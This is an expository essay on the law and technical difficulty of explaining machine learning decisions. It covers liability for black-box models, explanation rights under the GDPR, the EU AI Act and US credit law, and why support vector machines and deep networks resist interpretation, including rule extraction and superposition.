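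The reliance problem seems easier to solve than the intent problem, because no experiment on a network can establish what its owner intended. To test reliance, an expert can replace the false figures with true ones and see whether the network would still have bought the shares, provided the fund has kept a copy of the network from the time of the decision. Bathaee accepts that such experiments can help. They are less useful to an outsider suing the network's owner, because the outsider may have to make a plausible case before the court grants access to the model.

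Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how transparent the model is and how closely people supervise it. If a model is transparent and supervised, courts can apply the existing tests. If people supervise a black box, their reliance on something they did not understand becomes evidence about their state of mind, and in some cases of recklessness. If a transparent model runs with little supervision, its owner is liable for negligence, like an employer who trains or supervises staff badly. If a black box runs with little supervision, its owner bears the risk, even for harm that nobody could foresee. Where the law requires a justification for a decision, the user of an autonomous black box would have to prove that it was justified.

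He rejects strict liability (liability without fault) as a general rule, because developers cannot take precautions against harm they cannot predict and small companies could not afford the risk. But he accepts something equivalent for autonomous black boxes in dangerous settings, such as medical procedures. The two positions are compatible if the precaution he has in mind is withholding the model from use.

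Courts have always judged the decisions of people, whose reasoning is opaque too, but Bathaee argues that courts can question people, read their e-mails, and apply rules of thumb about human behavior. For example, they can treat an attempt to intimidate a witness as a sign of guilt. Nobody has comparable rules for a network that may rely on patterns people cannot perceive.

The objection still has some force. Bathaee notes that the *Davis* test often defeats claims against human officials, so black boxes make an existing difficulty worse. His remedy also borrows from old rules that can make employers liable for what their workers do, without proof of what the employers were thinking. In an eighteenth-century example he quotes, a tavern owner is liable when a servant sells bad wine, even if the owner never ordered the sale. Courts can therefore deal with opaque models through negligence and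 employer-style liability, but crimes and civil claims that require intent remain difficult.

### Legal duties to give reasons

Some laws require an explanation whether or not anyone has done wrong. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data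 would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so this right is already available. A company that doesn't understand its model can still give the kind of answer the court suggests by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. An applicant might learn that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, which is useful, but they still wouldn't know the rule the model applied.

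Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people ask an organization that used an AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right extends to decisions in which a person uses a model's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

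The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is now less clear when people can use it in practice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general application date did not change. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it may already formally apply. But it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so a rejected borrower can be confident of using it only from December 2027.

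In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow a lender to say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their relevance is unclear to the applicant, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. The circular is only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

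A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a lender can find the factors on which an applicant did worst. Even then, the answer can depend on whether the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied or only with those who narrowly passed, and the commentary allows both. A deep network does not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each one's contribution. If the estimate is wrong, the applicant may spend a year paying down a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

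## Why is a support vector machine hard to read, and what can be recovered from it?

The easiest SVM to read is a linear one, such as Burrell's spam filter. It represents an email as 1,899 variables, each recording only whether the email contains a particular word from a fixed vocabulary. (The vocabulary consists of stems, so "remove" and "removed" both count as "remov".) Each word has one weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email, plus an offset, and classifies the email as spam if the total is positive.

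"Our" has one of the largest weights, at about 0.5. "Click" has a slightly smaller weight, and "remov" has a weight of about 0.4. The weight of "Nigeria" is close to zero, although many people would take the word as a sign of the scam in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for a fee.

The largest weights are easy to find by sorting, but they don't by themselves determine how the filter classifies a particular email. "Our" and "click" together add almost 1 to the total, but 30 ordinary words with weights of −0.04 would subtract 1.2. The reader has to add up the weights of every word, and this sum does not resemble the way a person would judge the email. People recognize the scam by its story, but the filter ignores word order, so shuffling the words would not change the score.

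Small weights are no easier to interpret. A small weight on "Nigeria" may mean that few training emails contained the word, or that other words in the same emails supplied the same evidence. Training keeps the weight vector short, which spreads evidence across words that occur together. If ten words always appear together and their weights must add up to 0.5, ½‖w‖² is smallest when each weight is 0.05, so each word looks like weak evidence even though the ten together are strong evidence.

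### When a large weight only cancels noise

A variable can also have a large weight without carrying any information about the class. Many brain researchers have read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain performs a task, and a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned researchers about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

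In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with a heartbeat d, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, so x₁ − x₂ = s

The best classifier subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first's, with weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, even though the second sensor contains no brain signal.

In another example, the uninformative variable gets the larger weight. The first variable averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. Their noise is correlated within each class, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second variable twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true label, compared with 0.83 when using the first variable alone.

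*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example in which a blood marker indicates a disease, but the marker's normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. The paper concludes that linear models are harder to interpret than researchers widely assume.

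For linear models, Haufe and colleagues correct the problem by replacing each variable's weight with a number based on its covariance with the model's output. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the second variable's covariance with the output is 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0, as it should be. *Heritability of functional gradients in the human subcortico-cortical connectivity* applies this correction to an SVM's weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does the same for a related kernel method.

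The original weights still describe the model accurately. If the second sensor's reading rises and nothing else changes, the classifier's output falls. The weights are therefore needed to explain why the model gave an output, while the corrected numbers are needed to find which measurements are related to the disease. The correction fails when variables matter only in combination. In "exclusive or", each input has zero covariance with the output over the four cases, so the corrected numbers would both be zero, as if neither input mattered. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that noise-cancelling variables also mislead common explanation methods for more complex models.

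### What a kernel does to the weights

A kernel SVM attaches its weights to training examples, so the spam filter's list of word weights disappears. For a polynomial kernel, an engineer can recover a list of a different kind. The kernel (1 + x·z)² produces a weighted sum of all the monomials up to degree two, which are products of at most two variables. With 1,899 variables there are 1,805,950 of them:

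- 1 constant
- 1,899 single variables
- 1,899 squares
- 1,802,151 products of two different variables

To find the weight of x₁x₂, the engineer multiplies the two variables' values in each support vector, multiplies the product by aᵢyᵢ, adds up the results for all the support vectors and doubles the total. For "exclusive or" this gives −1, which matches the decision function −x₁x₂. At one second per weight, a person could read the degree 2 list in about three weeks. Degree 3 has 1,144,972,300 monomials, so reading its list would take 36 years. The Gaussian kernel's feature space is infinite-dimensional, so nobody could finish reading its list.

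Another approach is to look for a single input that represents the whole weight vector. A linear SVM for images has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a picture that people can look at. In a kernel SVM, the weight vector lies in the feature space, and to view it we would need its pre-image, meaning an input that the kernel maps to that vector. Usually there isn't one. In the "exclusive or" example, the kernel maps every input to a list of six numbers that begins with 1. The weight vector is

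0, 0, 0, −1/√2, 0, 0

It begins with 0, as does every multiple of it, so no input maps to any of them.

An algorithm can instead search for the input that comes closest. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the input with the highest output f(x). It may be worth seeing, but it is only one point on one side of the boundary, and a search that starts elsewhere may stop at a different local peak.

A reader could instead compare a new case with the support vectors most similar to it. This becomes harder as input variables are added, because distances between points become more alike. If the inputs have d independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages d/6, with a standard deviation of √(7d/180). The standard deviation is 84% of the average with two variables and 2.7% with 1,899.

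Suppose the Gaussian kernel's width is set so that two inputs at the average squared distance have a similarity of e⁻¹, about 0.37. With two variables, a squared distance one standard deviation below or above the average gives a similarity of 0.85 or 0.16, so some support vectors clearly resemble the new case and others don't. With 1,899 variables, those similarities are 0.38 and 0.36, so nearly all the support vectors are about equally similar to the new case, and the decision depends on many small differences. The effect is weaker in real data, where distances are more uneven because words and neighboring pixels tend to vary together.

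### Is dimensionality to blame?

People can follow some SVMs whose feature spaces have many dimensions, as in the "exclusive or" example, so the dimensionality that Bathaee blames does not always make an SVM hard to read. Even an SVM with a Gaussian kernel can be read if it has only one input variable, such as the dose of a drug, because anyone can plot f(x) against the dose and see which doses fall in each class.

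Adding input variables, by contrast, can make an SVM hard to read. Nobody can plot 1,899 of them, and the weighted sum over support vectors is a poor substitute. Each term reduces all the variables to a single similarity, which hides which variables made two cases alike (relevance scores try to divide the output among them). If the similarities are nearly equal, the sum does not single out a few stored examples as reasons either. Bathaee's examples count input variables, so his claim holds in the narrower form that many input variables make an SVM opaque when the kernel combines them. The linear spam filter has just as many variables, but people can still read it one word at a time.

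### Turning an SVM into rules

Rule extraction replaces the SVM's formula with if-then rules that give nearly the same decisions. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues divide the methods into two families. "Pedagogical" methods use only the SVM's inputs and outputs, and "decompositional" methods also use its internal parts, such as the support vectors or the boundary.

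A pedagogical method replaces the true label of every training example with the SVM's label, and can also generate artificial examples and label them with the SVM. An ordinary rule or tree learner then trains on these examples. Martens and colleagues point out that the new labels contain no contradictions, because every point on one side of the boundary has the same label. They report that rule learners can do better with these labels than with the original ones. But the new labels also include the SVM's mistakes.

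A tree learner such as C4.5 divides the examples by asking about one variable at a time. At each step it prefers questions that most reduce the entropy of the labels:

entropy = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₀ log₂ p₀

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two classes. Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels are the same. This step-by-step search can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In "exclusive or", asking about either input alone leaves an even mixture on both sides of the split, so neither question reduces the entropy, even though the two together classify every case.

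Trees also run short of data, because each split divides the examples into smaller groups. Trepan, a 1996 method designed for neural networks, generates more examples for any group that is too small and labels them with the original model. It can also test whether at least M of N conditions are true, which is often shorter than listing every combination. A rule format that allows "exactly one of these two conditions" can express "exclusive or" in one line.

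Martens and colleagues print rules for credit applications that another pedagogical method, Re-RX, extracted from a neural network. They note that the method would work equally well on an SVM. The rules first sort applicants by yes-or-no and whole-number facts. For customers of less than five years who want something other than a private loan, every rule then uses the same sum:

savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt

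Only the threshold differs. Two joint applicants need a sum above −1,939,300 if they own real estate and above −1,638,720 if they don't. Owning real estate is therefore worth the same as 300,580 in extra savings for them, and 441,300 for a single applicant. A loan officer could read that off the rules and challenge it, which would be very hard to do from a network's weights. But part of each rule is still a weighted sum, so Haufe and colleagues' warning applies to the negative weight on insurance.

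### Rules from support vectors and boundaries

SVM+Prototypes, from 2002, is a decompositional method that covers each class with boxes:

1. Divide the training examples into two groups according to the SVM's decisions.
2. Find the center of each group, called its prototype, and the support vector in the group that is farthest from it.
3. Draw a box with the prototype at its center and that support vector at a corner.
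4. Check whether the SVM gives the same label to all the corners. If so, turn the box into a rule, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
5. If not, divide the group into more clusters and repeat, up to a limit set by the user. Any boxes that remain at the limit also become rules.

The boxes can overlap or leave gaps, so a new case may match conflicting rules or none. Every rule also includes every input variable, so one rule for a 1,899-word filter would have 1,899 pairs of limits. Checking the corners becomes impossible with far fewer variables, because a box in d variables has 2ᵈ corners, which is more than a million when d is 20. Even if all the corners belong to the same class, a curved boundary can leave a region of the other class inside the box.

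Fung's method (2005) avoids overlaps but works only for linear classifiers. It scales the variables to run from 0 to 1, then looks for a box that touches the boundary at one corner and lies entirely on one side. It chooses the box with either the largest volume or the most training examples, then repeats the search in the regions the box leaves uncovered.

A two-variable example shows the drawback of describing an SVM with box-shaped rules. Suppose the SVM assigns an input to a class whenever x₁ + x₂ < 1. This region is a triangle, and the largest box, given by the rule "x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.5", covers half of it. Two smaller triangles remain, and a box covers half of each. After three rounds, seven rules cover 87.5% of a region that the inequality describes completely. With ten variables and the same kind of boundary, the first box covers only 0.036% of the region. It may cover a much larger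 share of the training data if the examples cluster inside it, but most readers would find the original weighted sum a better explanation.

ALBA (Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel, 2009) is an active-learning-based approach that concentrates on the SVM's decision boundary, where a rule learner is most likely to make mistakes. It uses the support vectors to find the boundary, generates extra examples near them, labels these with the SVM and trains a rule learner on all the examples. Martens et al. report that this improved both accuracy and comprehensibility on several public data sets.

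### Do the rules match the SVM?

Researchers judge extracted rules mainly by their fidelity, accuracy and number. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases that the rules and the SVM label the same way, and accuracy is the percentage that the rules label correctly. The number of rules is a rough measure of how easy they are to read.

Dhar and Cherkassky's *Visualization and Interpretation of SVM Classifiers* compares ALBA's rules with the original SVMs on two tasks. The first is an artificial problem with two input variables and 50 training points. The second is telling handwritten fives from eights, with 1,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

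| Task | SVM | SVM test error | Error of ALBA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | Narrow Gaussian kernel | 5.20% | 5.25% |
| Two variables | Wider Gaussian kernel | 5.05% | 5.10% |
| 784 pixels | Gaussian kernel | 1.23% | 6.48% |
| 784 pixels | Polynomial kernel, degree 3 | 1.98% | 8.47% |

The rules did almost as well as the SVMs with two variables, but with 784 they made four to five times as many errors on new images, even though both had classified every training image correctly. Martens and colleagues had written in 2008 that they knew of no extraction method that could deal flexibly with high-dimensional data, for which SVMs are especially suitable.

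The digit results also show that fidelity can make extracted rules look better than they are. Out of 1,866 test images, the Gaussian SVM got 23 wrong and its rules got 121 wrong. The two must therefore have disagreed on between 98 and 144 images, which puts fidelity between 92.3% and 94.7%. Even with fidelity that high, the rules are wrong about five times as often as the model they are supposed to explain.

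Fidelity also measures only whether the extracted rules and the SVM assign the same labels. If two variables always rise and fall together in the test data, a rule that uses one can match an SVM that uses the other in every case. Rules extracted from Pomerleau's steering network might have referred to the edge of the road, and they would have agreed perfectly with the network until the vehicle reached the bridge.

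The number of rules is an equally rough measure of readability. Martens and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered questions about a model shown as a decision table, a tree or written rules. People were fastest, most accurate and most confident with tables. In every format, they gave far fewer correct answers when the model was larger. So adding rules to raise fidelity can make the extracted model harder to understand, which defeats the purpose of extracting it.

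Martens and colleagues also want rules to agree with expert knowledge. For example, a higher income should never turn a good applicant into a bad one if everything else stays the same. This is a sensible requirement for a model that a bank will use, but it conflicts with fidelity if the SVM itself penalizes a higher income in some cases. Rules that describe the SVM accurately have to include that fault, and removing it from the rules would hide it from the people who need to fix it.

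### Plots of the model

Pictures can avoid some of these problems. One example is the nomogram, which Vilone and Longo (2020) include among the ways to explain a model in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. It gives each variable a scale that converts its value into points, which the user adds up by hand. This works if f(x) is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable. The Gaussian kernel does not allow it, because it multiplies the variables' contributions together. An engineer can instead use a sum of one-variable Gaussian kernels, which allows a curved scale for each variable but can't represent "exclusive or". In *White box radial basis function classifiers with component selection*, Van Belle and Lisboa take a related approach to clinical prediction, with a sparse classifier designed to be interpretable from the start.

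Dhar and Cherkassky prefer a plot that works with any kernel. They calculate f(x) for every example and draw a histogram of the values, with the boundary at 0 and the edges of the margin at −1 and +1. For the handwritten digits, many training images pile up at the edges of the margin, and the two classes are completely separate. The test images spread into the margin and the classes overlap, so the histograms show that the perfect separation in training did not carry over to new images.

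They also plotted an SVM that predicts whether patients will be alive a year after a blood or marrow transplant. The researchers who built it chose 14 variables from clinical, demographic and genetic data, and weighted a missed death three times as heavily as a false alarm, which pushes the model towards predicting death. When the SVM predicted survival, it was wrong about 7% of the time, and when it predicted death, about 47%, so a doctor can rely much more on its predictions of survival. The plot doesn't show which of the 14 variables led to either prediction, because it reduces each patient to a single number.

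### Can analysis of the model be enough?

The two SVMs for the two-variable task each made one mistake on 50 validation examples and had nearly identical test errors, yet ALBA extracted very different rules from them. Dhar and Cherkassky ask which set of rules a doctor should believe if the variables were a patient's symptoms. Training an SVM has a single solution only after someone has chosen the kernel and the constant C, and here the data did not determine that choice.

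They argue that this is normal for models built to predict. Classical statistics assumes that the data come from a true model plus noise. If researchers estimate that model well, they can interpret it, because there is only one. An SVM instead aims to make few errors on new cases, and many different functions may achieve that.

This view comes from the theory that Vapnik developed with Alexey Chervonenkis, known as VC theory. It measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3. A line can produce all eight labelings of three points that form a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen ("exclusive or" is one labeling that fails). With N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η for every classifier in the family at once:

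test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2N/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / N]

For straight-line classifiers trained on 1,000 examples, with η = 0.05, the added term is about 0.16. The bound assumes that training and test cases come from the same source, but it does not depend on what that source is. Two classifiers from the same family with the same training error get the same guarantee, even if they use different variables. For SVMs, other versions of the bound use the width of the margin, but they also do not depend on the source of the cases or on which variables the classifier uses.

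Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model's rules describe how the world works, and technical analysis of the model can't prove it either. This limitation matters much less when the question is about the model itself. A rejected borrower wants to know why the bank's SVM refused the loan, so it doesn't matter that another SVM would have predicted defaults equally well for other reasons. People can study the function the bank used by changing its inputs.

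Even then, someone has to judge the findings. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on chest X-rays and showed that the markers changed the networks' estimates. Recognizing that a marker is not a symptom required knowledge of how hospitals make X-rays.

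## Why is a deep network hard to read when every weight is visible?

People can read a linear spam filter one word at a time because every weight belongs to a named word and has the same effect in every email. A deep network's weights lack both properties, and there are usually far more of them.

### The number of weights

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies small networks that recognize handwritten digits. One has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and ten outputs, for a total of 59,210 weights and offsets. At one number per second, a person could read them all in about 16 hours.

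Language models are much larger. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Reading them at one per second would take about 89,000 years. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of neurons and use only a few of them for each token. Processing a single token still uses 104 billion parameters, which would take about 3,300 years to read. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the world's largest open model.

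Size explains why nobody can follow such a model number by number, but not why reading the digit network's numbers would explain so little. After two working days reading all 59,210 of them, a person still wouldn't know why the network mistakes a particular 4 for a 9. A linear spam filter with 59,210 words would be just as long, but a reader could look up a single word's weight and learn something that holds for every email. Søgaard considers size the source of this kind of opacity, but accepts that the dependencies between a network's weights add to its complexity.

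The number of parameters is also a poor guide to what a model computes. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, lists Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters each, but the newer K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points higher because of further training.

### Layers that build on layers

In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on the weights in other layers and on which neurons are active. In the digit network, every path from a pixel to an output passes through one neuron in each of the three hidden layers, so 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 paths connect each pixel to each output. Leaving the offsets aside, a path contributes the pixel's brightness multiplied by the four weights along it if all three neurons are active, and nothing otherwise. A weight between a pixel and a neuron in the first hidden layer lies on 4,096 of the paths to each output.

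A network with one input shows what this does to the meaning of a weight. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a layer of four neurons whose outputs combine into a zigzag. The following weights produce one:

F(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(8x − 2) + ReLU(8x − 4) − ReLU(8x − 6)

As x goes from 0 to 1, F rises to 1, falls to 0, rises to 1 again and falls back to 0, which makes four straight pieces. If F(x) goes through an identical second layer, the output repeats the whole zigzag on each of those pieces, which makes 16. With L layers there are 4ᴸ pieces, so ten layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce more than a million. A single layer of 40 neurons could produce at most 41.

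In the two-layer version, raising the first layer's first weight from 4 to 4.1 increases the final output from 0.80 to 0.82 at x = 0.05, but decreases it from 0.40 to 0.36 at x = 0.1. The direction changes because the second layer's zigzag is rising in the first case and falling in the second. A reader who looked only at the first layer could not tell whether raising the weight would increase or decrease the output.

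With more inputs, the pieces become linear regions, areas of the input space where the network computes a single weighted sum. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) compare a layer to a fold in the space. If someone folds a sheet of paper several times and cuts it once, the cut appears in many places when the sheet is unfolded. Similarly, a boundary that a late layer draws once can reappear in every area that earlier layers folded together. By Montúfar and colleagues' formulas, 20 neurons with two inputs can make at most 211 regions in a single layer, but two layers of ten can make at least 1,400.

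These figures describe what a network could do with specially chosen weights, and trained networks fall far short of them. Hanin and Rolnick show that adding a little random noise to the weights of a zigzag network destroys most of its pieces. They also trained digit networks to between 95% and 98% accuracy and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. For the network with 192 hidden neurons, that suggests a few hundred regions along a line, whereas the theoretical limit is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. So the exponential count is a poor estimate of how complicated a real network is, though it does show how much a few stacked neurons can do.

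The difficulty disappears within a single region. Montúfar and colleagues record which neurons are active for a given image and multiply out the weights, which gives an exact formula with one weight per pixel. That formula is as readable as a linear SVM's, but it holds only up to the region's edge. Hanin and Rolnick found that the typical distance from an input to the nearest edge is roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons. People can therefore work out what the network does at one exact input, but composition makes it hard to state a rule that covers many inputs.

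Søgaard points out that engineers can translate a network into a decision tree, and concludes that the network's computations are no more complicated than a tree's. One such tree would test whether each neuron is active and end each branch in a weighted sum. For the digit network, it could need up to 2¹⁹² branches, although many combinations of active neurons may never occur. The translation makes every step familiar but loses the short description that the layers provided.

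### Nobody chose the parts

A programmer writing a digit recognizer by hand might write one routine to find closed loops and another to find horizontal bars, and name them accordingly. Burrell found that the hidden neurons in her digit network did not divide the task this way. Training the network again on the same data produced different hidden neurons, so an explanation of one neuron in the first network would not apply to the neuron in the same position in the second.

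Part of the difference between two runs can be trivial. A hidden layer passes on a sum with one term for each neuron, and the order of the terms does not matter, so reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Each neuron must keep all its weights when it moves, because shuffling individual weights would change what the network computes. A layer of n neurons has n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Ten neurons have 3,628,800, and the three layers of 64 together have about 10²⁶⁷. ReLU networks also have infinitely many rescaled versions that compute the same function, like the "exclusive or" network with doubled weights into one neuron and a halved weight out of it.

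These equivalent versions make it hard to tell from the weights whether two networks compute the same function, but they don't make either network harder to understand.

The residual stream of a transformer allows a more troublesome kind of rearrangement. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that an engineer could apply any reversible linear transformation to the numbers in the stream and build the reverse transformation into the weights that read them. Every number could change while the outputs stayed the same, so there is no reason to expect the 100th number, taken alone, to mean anything. Neurons in an MLP layer are different because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. This makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

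A part that nobody designed can still have a meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying neurons in InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and similar ones in three other image networks. Another family of neurons responds where fine detail on one side of an area meets smooth texture on the other. The researchers had not expected these neurons, but concluded that they help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. They call their evidence for similarities between networks anecdotal, but it still counts against treating Burrell's result as typical of all networks. Because nobody designed the parts, they come without labels. People have to discover what each one does, and their own ideas about how to divide the task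 may mislead them.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is much harder to label. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it might detect some subtle property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

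Neurons with several meanings also make the weights between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can adjust or interpret one of them separately.

The problem seemed worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning appeared to be rare in large models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

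In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron responds to cars by detecting windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing saves neurons for other uses. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can determine which is present from the whole pattern of activations.

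They called this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues developed it into a fuller hypothesis. A learned feature, such as "car", corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength xᵢ, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A later neuron can measure one feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the other features add nothing to the measurement. But an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, so a layer that stores more features than it has neurons must let some directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the features then can't each have their own neuron.

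The overlap can be very small in a space with many dimensions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on another open Chinese model, lists a layer width of 7,168 numbers for the larger version. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A standard bound on random directions shows that at least 60 million directions can fit in such a space with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. The bound doesn't show that the model stores 60 million features.

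### Five learned features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the directions W₁, W₂ and so on, and each entry of WᵀW is the inner product of two of them. The researchers generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They also gave the features different importance weights, which determined how much an error in each one added to the loss.

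With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

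Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. If each has length 1, neighbors overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and non-neighbors by cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the five restored values before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns both negative values into zero, which leaves false readings of 0.31 for the two neighbors. An offset b of −0.31 would remove those too, but would also reduce the correct reading to 0.69. Making the directions about 20% longer and the offset −0.45 brings the correct reading back to 1, although weaker signals still come out too low.

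The table shows the readings without any offset when one or two features are present at full strength.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

If features 1 and 3 are present together, feature 2 gets the strongest reading even though it is absent. No offset can fix this, because any offset large enough to remove the false reading would also remove the correct ones, which are weaker. Five of the ten possible pairs have this problem.

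Sparsity makes the arrangement worthwhile because such pairs seldom occur. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are present in about 8% of cases, and at 99% in about one case in 1,000. At 50% the figure is 81%, so the errors would outweigh the benefit of storing extra features. Real data may well be sparse, since most photographs contain no dog and most words do not refer to a particular famous person. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

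The ReLU is just as important. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it, which never stored more features than it had dimensions. In a linear network, a false reading of −0.81 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.81, and the loss from overlaps always cancels the gain from storing an extra feature. A ReLU sets negative false readings to zero, so they add nothing to the loss when only one feature is present.

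The experiment proves that training can produce superposition, but the researchers considered it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. They chose the features in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. They also had difficulty defining "feature", and their preferred definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, is by their own admission slightly circular. If superposition is common in real networks, studying neurons one at a time will often fail, and researchers will need to find the underlying directions, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do. In late 2026, other researchers challenged the belief that neurons in large networks are so tangled.

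### Which causes apply to a kernel SVM?

A kernel SVM can store more numbers than a small network. The ten degree-7 boundaries for the postal digits use up to 486,000 stored numbers, about eight times as many as Hanin and Rolnick's digit network. But nearly all of these numbers are pixels in training images, which people can look at.

Because an SVM does not stack learned layers, raising the weight aᵢ of one support vector by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 × yᵢK(xᵢ, x), whatever the other weights are. A Gaussian kernel is always positive, so with one the change always favors that support vector's class and cannot reverse as it does in the zigzag. The input variables still interact, as they do in a network, so the effect of brightening one pixel can depend on all the others. This helps explain why, as Søgaard notes, people commonly call kernel SVMs opaque too.

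An SVM also learns its boundary from data, but two runs with the same data and settings produce the same boundary. Reordering the support vectors doesn't change that boundary, just as reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's output. Reordering support vectors causes no confusion, though, because each one is a recognizable training example.

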